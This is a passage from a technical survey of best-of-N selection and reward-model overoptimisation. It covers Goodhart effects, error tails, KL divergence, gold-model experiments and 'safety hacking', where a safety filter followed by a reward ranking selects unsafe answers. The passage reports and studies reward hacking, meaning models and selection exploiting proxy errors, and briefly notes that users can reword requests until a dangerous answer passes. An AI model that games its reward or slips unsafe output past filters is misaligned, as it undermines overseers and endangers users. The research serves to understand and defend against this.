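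Adversarial failures require someone who responds to the score. In the usual example, which may be untrue, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A fixed model can't respond to the score, but its users and developers can. A user who wants a dangerous answer can reword the request until the selection lets one through. A developer who trains the next model on outputs chosen by best-of-N may teach it the score's errors. A model may also have learned such errors already, if its earlier training rewarded outputs that a similar judge scored highly.

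*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not account for adversarial effects, on the grounds that the models in its experiments were not capable enough to produce them. It advises caution in applying its results to more capable models.

### Why the tail of the error matters

For selection from a fixed model, much depends on how often the score has very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the true value plus an error. They prove what happens to the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. Selecting above a threshold is close to best-of-N, where the winner comes from roughly the top 1/N of answers.

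The result of selecting hard depends on whether the error in the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value of the top-scoring answers falls back to that of a random answer as selection gets harder. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the selected answers are no worse on average than random ones. If the error is independent and has a thin enough tail, the average true value keeps rising, without limit if the true value has no upper bound.

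The table shows the results for two error distributions when true safety is standard normal. The heavy-tailed error exceeds any value x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The other error is standard normal, as in the earlier example.

| Answers selected by score | Average true safety, heavy-tailed error | Average true safety, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
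| Top 0.1% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Top one in a million | 0.03 | 3.5 |

With the heavy-tailed error, only about one answer in 1,000 scores above 10. Nearly all of these answers score that high because of a large error, since a true safety of 10 is extremely rare. Among the top 10%, however, the two kinds of error look almost the same. A developer who tested at N = 10 would therefore learn very little about what happens at N = 1,000.

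Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. These results suggest thin-tailed errors, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million answers.

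#### Errors that depend on true safety

A thin tail is reassuring only if the error is independent of true safety, which is impossible for many safety scores. Suppose true safety is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and the score is a probability between 0 and 1. The score can only be too low for a safe answer or too high for an unsafe one, so unless it is perfect, its error depends on true safety. The earlier case, in which 1% of answers were unsafe but scored highest, can occur on this scale. There is no heavy tail because no score exceeds 1, but best-of-500 still returns an unsafe answer 99% of the time.

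It doesn't help much if the errors average out to zero at every level of safety. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true safety is standard normal. The score is exact for answers whose true safety is below −1 or above 1, but it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for everything between. A score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a middling answer with a lucky error. As the threshold rises, the average true safety of the selected answers settles at 1 and stops improving. (*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy range the safer answers need less luck, so they dominate at high scores.)

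Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why experiments had found that true quality falls under strong optimisation, even though the reward models they tested seemed to have thin tails.

#### Benign, weak and strong

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) introduced the terms "weak" for cases where optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and "strong" for cases where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and defined four outcomes of increasingly hard selection.

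| Outcome | Average value of the goal among selected answers |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum, and the score stays correlated with the goal |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the correlation fades to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum |

The example with two standard normal distributions is benign. Among answers that all score very high, the exact score says almost nothing about which is safest, but they are much safer than ordinary answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi generalise it to normal errors that are correlated with the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then each extra point of a high score brings on average

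(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of the goal. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is one half, as before. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so every extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of true safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. A safety score doesn't come with that guarantee, as the inverted prototype score in Kadadekar's audit showed.

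In an example of the strong form, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the error tends to be largest when the goal is close to 0. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for answers of almost no value. Answers scoring above 100 have an average value of about one ten-thousandth for one setting of the error's shape, and about one hundred-millionth for a setting with a thinner tail. A thinner tail makes things worse here, whereas a heavier tail makes things worse when the error is independent of the goal, so a developer can't judge the danger from the tail alone.

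### Measuring how hard selection pushes

To compare best-of-N with training, a developer needs a common measure of how far each one moves the model's output. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become and averages it over the outputs that the new system produces.

As the first section explained, best-of-N makes an answer N × u^(N−1) times as likely, where u is the share of the reference model's answers that it outscores. The logarithm of this is log N + (N − 1) log u, and among the winners log u averages −1/N. The divergence is therefore

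log N − (N − 1)/N

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| N | Divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate by the selection score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The last column comes from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the best-of-N winner beats a single random answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Measured by the selection score, most of the available improvement comes from the first few candidates.

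Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. It is exact in the ideal case where scores never tie and every answer is vanishingly rare, and very nearly exact when the pool is unlikely to contain the same answer twice. For N = 16, the formula is off by at most 0.0005 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million.

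The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when outputs are short or repetitive. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. At most, best-of-N always returns the higher-scoring answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. Stock refusals can cause the same problem in safety selection. If a model gives one identical refusal 30% of the time and the score always ranks it highest, the divergence levels off at about 1.20 nats, whereas the formula gives 4.55 nats at N = 256.

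#### Selection compared with training

Best-of-N applies mild optimisation pressure because the divergence grows with the logarithm of N. Doubling a large N adds only about 0.7 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates per prompt, whereas a training run can move a model that far without extra sampling later. In several studies that Beirami and colleagues cite, best-of-N also achieved a higher win rate at a given divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

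However, two methods with the same divergence can carry different risks. Under the heavy-tailed error from the earlier table, answers scoring above 1,000 occur about once in a billion. If training leads a model to give such an answer on one prompt in 200, its average score rises by about 7.5, but the divergence is only 0.07 nats, a small fraction of the divergence for best-of-16. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some model has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like. Best-of-N can't favour a few very rare answers this strongly at such a low divergence, because it never makes an answer more than N times as likely.

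The trick did not work on the reward model that Kwa and colleagues tested. They searched for the token sequences with the highest reward. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the base model's answers. But the base model was so unlikely to produce it that using it for 1% of answers would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base model.

### Does true safety have to fall eventually?

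Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", about the whole curve of true reward as selection gets stronger. It applies to methods with a single setting for strength, such as N in best-of-N, and holds under three conditions.

1. When the setting rises, higher scores must gain probability relative to lower ones, for every pair of scores.
2. The rate at which a score gains or loses probability, in proportion to what it already has, must itself increase with the score.
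3. The true reward must be bounded and can't be negative.

Best-of-N meets the theorem's first two conditions once ranks replace the raw scores. When all the theorem's conditions hold, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

True reward can then follow four patterns. It may improve steadily, as it does with independent normal errors. It may rise and then fall, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking and which happened when 1% of outputs falsely received top scores. It may fall and then rise, or decline from the start. The word "inevitability" in the title is therefore misleading, because steady improvement is also possible.

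The theorem also claims slightly too much. Suppose answers are safe only if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. This meets all three conditions, and the chance that best-of-N returns a safe answer is

0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

The chance rises from 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, falls to about 5% at N = 45, and rises again to 99% at N = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof treats each value of N separately, which isn't enough to control how the slope changes between them.

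For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if average true reward, plotted against the rank of the score, changes direction at most once. A score that is informative up to some point and misleading beyond it meets this condition. The developer can then rely on the earlier check at several values of N, and stop increasing N once true safety clearly begins to fall.

### Coverage and the cost of a large N

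The curves so far come from assumptions about particular errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a developer who knows only the average size of the errors can guarantee. They bound how far the average true reward of best-of-N falls below that of a hypothetical better model.

The bound depends on coverage, which describes how readily the reference model produces the better model's answers. The coverage coefficient is the better model's probability of giving an answer divided by the reference model's probability of giving it, averaged over the better model's answers. If the better model gives only the safest 1% of the reference model's answers, in the same proportions, each is 100 times as likely as under the reference model, and the coefficient is 100. A higher coefficient means worse coverage, so the developer needs more candidates to find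 an answer as good as the better model's.

The other ingredient is ε², the average squared error of the score on ordinary answers from the reference model. Once N is large enough relative to the coverage coefficient C, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

R × C / N + √(N × ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises. Best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, so it can multiply the average squared error by up to N. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the second term is 0.4 at N = 16. At N = 100 it is 1, the whole range of the reward, and the guarantee is worthless.

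Huang and colleagues also prove that for any N there are cases in which the loss is about as large as the second term of the upper bound, so the bound is not just too pessimistic. For example, with N = 16, suppose that 15 in 16 answers have a true reward of 0.6 and a correct score, while the remaining 1 in 16 have a true reward of 0.2 but a score just above 0.6. The average squared error is 0.4² / 16, or 0.01, so ε is 0.1. Best-of-16 returns one of the overrated answers 64% of the time and loses 0.26 on average, about ten times as much as a single random answer would. Selection can therefore be clearly worse than no selection even when the score is accurate on 15 answers out of 16.

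Tuning N helps but doesn't remove the problem. With the best N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas with the best possible method it would shrink in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. Huang and colleagues construct a more cautious selection rule that achieves the better rate and doesn't get worse as N grows.

Best-of-N reaches the better rate if coverage is uniform, meaning that no answer is far more likely under the better model than under the reference model. This condition is demanding because one rare answer can violate it. Suppose the better model gives a particular answer one time in 10,000 and is 100,000 times as likely to give it as the reference model is. That answer adds only 10 to the average ratio between the two models' probabilities, but it raises the maximum ratio to 100,000.

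A developer usually knows neither C nor ε, and both vary from prompt to prompt. An N that is right for everyday questions may be far too large for a subject on which the score is inaccurate.

### Judging best-of-N by its win rate

The results of Huang and colleagues are compatible with Sriraman and Block's proof that tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate. That proof means that no method working from the same samples and scores can guarantee a meaningfully higher win rate. The two analyses, both of which Block worked on, use different definitions of success and different measures of the score's errors.

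| | Analysis by average reward (2025) | Analysis by win rate (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | High average true reward | Winning many comparisons with a random reference answer |
| Error of the score | Average squared difference from the true reward | Share of answer pairs that the score puts in the wrong order |
| Best-of-N with the right N | Below the best possible in general | Best possible, up to a logarithmic factor |
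| Best-of-N with N too large | Can do badly | Can do badly |

Sriraman and Block argue that their error measure, the share of wrongly ordered pairs, suits best-of-N better than squared error does. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, best-of-N still picks the same answers and the share of wrongly ordered pairs stays the same, but the squared error changes a lot. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so there may be no true numerical reward from which to calculate a squared error.

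They also measure coverage differently, counting only the part of each probability ratio that exceeds a limit M instead of averaging the full ratios. A few answers with huge ratios can dominate the average, but they hardly affect a win rate, because each answer can win or lose a comparison only once.

A large N is still a danger under their bound, because the error term is N times the share of wrongly ordered pairs, again leaving out a logarithmic factor. If the score orders 1% of pairs wrongly, this term is 0.16 at N = 16 and reaches 1, the highest possible win rate, at N = 100.

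The right analysis for a safety score depends on whether harm comes in degrees. If each answer is simply safe or unsafe, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and tuned best-of-N is optimal by both. If some unsafe answers are much worse than others, win rate doesn't measure how much worse they are. Suppose ordinary answers all have a true safety of 0, and a selection rule returns an answer worth 1 on 95% of prompts and −100 on the other 5%. Its win rate is 95%, but its average true safety is −4.05, so users would be better off with an ordinary answer every time.

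## How large is overoptimisation in experiments?

In theory, true quality can rise, level off or fall as N grows, so the size of the effect must be measured experimentally. Researchers select outputs by one score at many values of N, then check the selected outputs against a more accurate measure of quality. For mathematics problems, this can be an answer key. For open-ended answers, it would ideally be human judgement, but plotting a full curve takes a great many judgements, partly because quality differs little between neighbouring values of N. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model's score to stand in for true quality.

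### The gold-model design

The standard version of this design, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, has four steps.

1. The reference model, here with 1.2 billion parameters, writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% for testing.
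3. They train smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, to predict these preferences. These are the proxies.
4. They run best-of-N with a proxy and record the winner's gold score as N grows.

The design can show how far a learned score departs from the judgements it was meant to learn when a developer selects strongly for high scores, but not how far those judgements depart from what people want. The gold model is itself a proxy trained on human preferences, and it makes mistakes. The smaller models share its GPT-3 architecture and may share some of its mistakes, in which case the gold score could keep rising while true quality falls.

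One example from the paper shows both the effect and this limitation. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy has 12 million parameters.

| N | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A claim about stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
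| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 solves the riddle, but best-of-100 gets it wrong even though the proxy score has almost quadrupled. The gold score then rises again and is highest for the pothole, a worse answer than the sponge. Curves for single prompts are often this erratic, so researchers average over many prompts.

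### Getting the whole curve from one pool

Researchers can reuse one pool of scored answers for every N up to the size of the pool. This works because best-of-N depends only on how true quality varies with the rank of the score, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains. The usual estimate averages the winner's gold score over every possible subset of N answers.

Suppose a pool contains four answers. Their gold scores, ordered from highest to lowest proxy score, are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The estimate for N = 1 is the average, 0.40. Of the six possible pairs, the first answer has the higher proxy score in three, the second in two and the third in one, so the estimate for N = 2 is (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.45. The estimate is 0.35 for N = 3 and 0.20 for N = 4. Selection helps a little at first and then does harm, because the answer with the highest proxy score has a low gold score.

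The estimate is least reliable at the right-hand end of the curve. When N equals the pool size, there is only one subset, so the result depends on a single answer per prompt.

### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the average gold score under best-of-N. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in gold score over a single random answer is then

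gain = d(a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b.

The normal model from the earlier section on matching metrics helps to explain the constants a and b. In that model the gain is ρ × σ × m_N, and m_N is close to 1.3 times d over the whole range of N in these experiments. An imperfect proxy with normal errors would therefore have a smaller a than a perfect one, but b would be almost zero and the gain would never fall. Gao and colleagues similarly link the shortfall in a to regressional error, and b mostly to extremal failures, in which selection picks answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

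The table applies the formula to two invented proxies. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| N | d | Better proxy (a = 1.0, b = 0.2) | Worse proxy (a = 0.6, b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.10 |

The gain peaks at 25 candidates with the worse proxy and at about 1,400 with the better one. Past the peak, each extra candidate reduces the gain only slightly, because d grows slowly with N. With the better proxy, the whole gain would disappear only at about 200 billion candidates per prompt.

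The researchers chose the formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. It still fitted when they then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so a developer can't infer the gold score from the observed proxy score.

#### What changed the curve

Both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so hard selection did less damage.

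More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though a and b did not change with the amount of data in any simple way. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Four passes over a small set of comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

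Weak evidence suggests that two proxies with the same error on ordinary test comparisons are equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data. If so, ordinary tests are more informative about overoptimisation than the previous section's worst cases suggest. But these proxies all learned from the same gold model in the same way, and scores from different sources may fail in more varied ways.

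A reference model with six billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covers only these two sizes.

#### Selection and reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, d(a − b × log d). At a given divergence, reinforcement learning had gained less and overoptimised less than best-of-N. This does not make it safer, because training can reach much larger divergences. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked far more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher peak gold score.

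The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons between answers as the gold standard and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

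### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, return to the question that the 2022 study left unsettled, which is how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. They derive a limit for an idealised case and then test its shape. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

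σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt.

The two quantities inside the minimum are separate limits. The first comes from the divergence, since a model that stays close to the reference model can improve by only a limited amount. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of those answers suit the prompt, and the best of that many random draws is only a limited amount above average.

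Suppose one answer in 100 is relevant to a given prompt. The second limit is then about 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the possible gain.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then used it to select among N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N. These peaks rose roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

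The exact form is less certain than those figures suggest. A curve in log M explained practically the same amount, 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) had a small but statistically significant advantage. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so they test the shape of the predicted growth but not its size. The finding that each doubling of the data adds little is secure.

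The same shape appeared when the researchers replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning. It also appeared when they drew the labels at random, giving the better answer a higher chance of winning, which changed 33.6% of the labels. On the four prompts they examined, the real gold scores were not quite normally distributed, with low scores more spread out than high ones.

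These results mostly add to the 2022 study. In both, gains grow at first with the square root of the divergence, and the new results also give a rule for how more data raises the ceiling. But the theory does not explain why quality falls beyond the peak. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, and selecting harder on such an estimate never lowers the average gold score. The fall must therefore come from errors that real proxies make beyond those of the best estimate.

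### A proxy that is wrong only at the top

Khalaf and colleagues designed an experiment in which they knew exactly where the proxy failed. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and used an existing reward model for summaries as the true reward. The proxy matched the true reward except among the best summaries, where they reversed the order so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. In different versions, they reversed the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%.

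One experiment measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10%. As the number of candidate summaries, N, grew towards 1,000, this rate rose and then fell, and the size of the fall depended on how much of the top of the score ranking had been reversed. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting did about 10% better than best-of-N from around N = 50.

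The design of this experiment keeps the failure mild. With a very large N, best-of-N returns the worst summary in the reversed group, which is still better than 95% of all summaries. In the previous section's example, where 1% of answers were unsafe and outscored all the rest, best-of-500 returned an unsafe answer 99% of the time. The share of answers that the score gets wrong is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which also depends on how bad those answers are.

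### Proxies trained on imperfect labels

In their second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used trained proxies instead of building in an error. The answers came from an existing collection, with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing language models. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters each, on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of answers. Half of the proxies were trained on clean labels and half on data with 25% of the labels made wrong at random, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The researchers ran each combination four times, for a total of 32 training runs. They then used each proxy to score all the answers to 800 prompts.

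True reward followed several patterns.

| What happened as N grew | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| True reward rose, then fell | Some clean-label runs with 10,000 and 20,000 pairs; more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data |
| True reward fell from the start | Runs in which the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout |
| True reward fell or stayed flat, then rose at large N | Noisy-label runs with 20,000 and 80,000 pairs |

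The single-peak theorem allows all three patterns. Wrong labels made overoptimisation worse, but it also occurred without them. In the runs where true reward fell from the start, the best choice was N = 1, which means no selection.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on little data may give a misleading early gain, whereas with more data its errors may show up as soon as selection begins. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, in which more data raised the gold score. The difference may come from Khalaf and colleagues' proxies, which were very small and were trained for five passes over their data. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a proxy trained on 80,000 comparisons is safe to select by.

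### Checking against an answer key

Experiments that check answers against an answer key avoid the doubts about gold models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report such results as a baseline for comparison with a remedy for overoptimisation. They generated up to 512 answers to each problem with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and used a small open reward model to select among them. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

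| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

On GSM8K, hard selection left accuracy almost eight percentage points below its level at the best N. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two other reward models, and Schweisthal and colleagues found the same pattern with different models again, so the GSM8K result doesn't depend on one score. On BigBench-Hard, selection reduced accuracy to a tenth of its peak.

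One of the winning answers shows how this happens. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question is how much Raymond's and David's amounts differ. David does 100 pounds and Raymond does 200, so the correct answer is 100. The answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 has numbered steps and defined variables, but it uses half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and gets 50. On another problem, a short, correct answer ranked 976th out of 1,000.

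Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting errors rather than reasoning errors. The prompt told the model to finish with its answer in a fixed format, and the laundry answer didn't follow it. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some don't follow the format. A reward model that scores long explanations highly may favour those answers, and an automatic marker would then count them as wrong. An answer in the wrong format is a real failure if a program has to read it, but it matters less to a person.

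### What training on a poor proxy can do

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a reward to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than to select among its outputs. The reward counted legal citations, legal terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answers were correct. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions before and after training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
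|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave a readable yes or no | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those that gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Score for looking lawyerly (0 to 1) | 0.836 | 0.982 |

Most of the trained model's responses were missing an answer rather than giving a wrong one. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, but the program cut every response off at 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the yes or no at the end. As the responses grew longer, the cutoff probably removed the final line. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a test with a higher token limit would settle. The accuracy among readable answers is based on only about 35 responses, and the whole study on one model and one training run.

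The last row of the table shows a diagnostic the researchers designed to detect style without substance. It ended near its maximum, but it was already high before training, and after training it was high for nearly every response, right or wrong. In practice it measured little besides length, which was one of the features the reward had pushed up. A warning score built from the same features as the selection score has the same weakness.

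Selection can also go badly wrong on such a proxy if the failure is already common. Before training, 10% of responses had no readable answer. If those responses always had the highest proxy scores, best-of-16 would return one of them on 81% of questions. But best-of-16 can make a failure at most 16 times as common, whereas training could make even a very rare failure the norm.

### What may carry over to safety scores

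Almost all of this evidence concerns quality or correctness, and none of these experiments had people judge whether the selected answers were safe. Yu and colleagues expect their findings to extend to safety, but they tested only reasoning tasks.

The basic mechanism should be the same for safety scores, because the previous section's account of the rise and fall applies to them as much as to any other scores. Overoptimisation can also be measured in the same way, if people label the pool of answers for safety.

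The numbers from the gold-model experiments probably don't apply to a training-free safety score. The proxies in those experiments learned directly from the gold model's judgements, whereas a training-free score has no such link to the standard by which people will judge it. The experiments may therefore understate how badly such a score can fail. The findings about training data don't apply to a self-probe or a prompted judge, since the developer trains nothing.

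Average scores are also a better measure of quality than of safety. A fall of half a percentage point on GSM8K would hardly matter, but if the share of safe answers fell from 99.5% to 99.0%, the number of unsafe answers would double. On a test with 1,000 prompts, that means about five more unsafe answers, a difference that noise could easily hide.

Systems that combine a safety filter with a reward score can also suffer from safety hacking, where they select an unsafe answer that the filter let through. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* distinguishes this from ordinary overoptimisation, which could happen even if every answer that passed the filter were safe.

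## What happens when a safety filter is followed by a reward ranking?

Constrained best-of-N filters candidates for safety, then returns the remaining candidate with the highest reward score. Both the safety score and the reward score are imperfect. When the filter passes an unsafe answer by mistake, the reward model ranks that answer alongside the safe ones.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies when a safety filter followed by a reward ranking leads to safety hacking, the selection of an unsafe answer that passed the filter. Despite the name, safety hacking doesn't require an attacker, because ordinary sampling and ranking can produce it.

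### Contamination and amplification

Suppose a filter accepts 100 candidates and three of them are unsafe. Picking an accepted answer at random would return an unsafe one 3% of the time. If the reward ranking returns an unsafe answer 20% of the time, the ranking has added 17 percentage points to that rate.

The share of unsafe answers among those accepted depends on the filter and on how many unsafe answers the reference model produces. *RealGuard* (2026) compares ready-made safety classifiers on harmful answers from five benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of them, the stricter setting of the largest Qwen3Guard caught 83.0%, and Roblox Guard caught 86.3%. If 20% of a model's answers are unsafe and the filter accepts every safe one, about 10% of the accepted answers are unsafe when the filter catches 54% of unsafe answers, and about 4% when it catches 83%. A stricter threshold lowers these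 shares but also rejects more safe answers.

A small average error limits contamination but not amplification. If the filter's threshold is 0.95, an unsafe answer that passes has a true safety of 0 and a score of at least 0.95, so its squared error is at least 0.90. If the average squared error over all candidates is 0.01, at most about 1.1% of candidates can be unsafe answers that pass.

### When the unsafe answers win

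Pick any reward score t. Let p be the chance that a single sampled answer is safe, passes the filter and has a reward score above t. Let q be the same chance for an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that constrained best-of-N returns an unsafe answer with a probability of at least

(1 − p)^N − (1 − p − q)^N

The first term is the chance that no safe accepted answer scores above t. Subtracting the second term removes the cases where no unsafe accepted answer scores above t either. In the remaining cases, at least one unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe one does, so the reward ranking selects an unsafe answer.

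If p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, for example, the probability of safety hacking is at least 14% with 16 candidates and at least 71% with 256. Swapping p and q gives a lower limit on the chance that a safe answer wins. So if safe answers instead reach high rewards ten times as often as unsafe ones, safety hacking happens at most 29% of the time with 256 candidates.

The bound holds for any t, so t can rise as N grows. Safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if, for some rising sequence of thresholds, the expected number of safe answers scoring above t shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This requires the unsafe answers that pass the filter to have a heavier upper tail of reward scores than the safe ones. The unsafe answers can still have a lower average reward. They can also be very rare, which only means that the failure appears at a larger N.

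This condition is easier to meet than the heavy-tail condition in Kwa and colleagues' work on Goodhart's law. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed for both safe and unsafe answers, a wider spread of errors among the unsafe answers is enough, provided that true rewards stay within a finite range. In the earlier results, normal errors were harmless when they were independent of true safety, but here their spread depends on whether the answer is safe.

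If the condition holds for only 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking will still be at least 5% once N is large enough.

#### Why accurate scores are not enough

Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which both models have tiny average errors and selection still fails. The reference model gives a safe answer 99.99% of the time and an unsafe one 0.01% of the time. The filter scores the safe answer perfectly but gives the unsafe one 0.95, which is just enough to pass. The two answers have the same true reward, but the reward model overrates the unsafe one by 0.1.

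The filter's root-mean-square error is then 0.0095 and the reward model's is 0.001. Both would appear very accurate in a test on random answers. But constrained best-of-N returns the unsafe answer whenever the pool contains it, as happens with the falsely top-scoring answers described earlier.

How often the unsafe answer wins depends on N, the number of candidates. In this example, it wins about 2.5% of the time with 256 candidates, and 99% of the time only with about 46,000. The theorem shows that average accuracy can't rule out failure, but it gives little indication of whether a system that samples a few dozen answers will fail often.

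### A toy problem with three kinds of answer

A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows amplification. Its filter accepts any answer with a safety score of at least 0.8. The reward model's score is the true reward plus a normally distributed error.

| Kind of answer | Share of candidates | Safety score | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, accepted | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
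| Unsafe, accepted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

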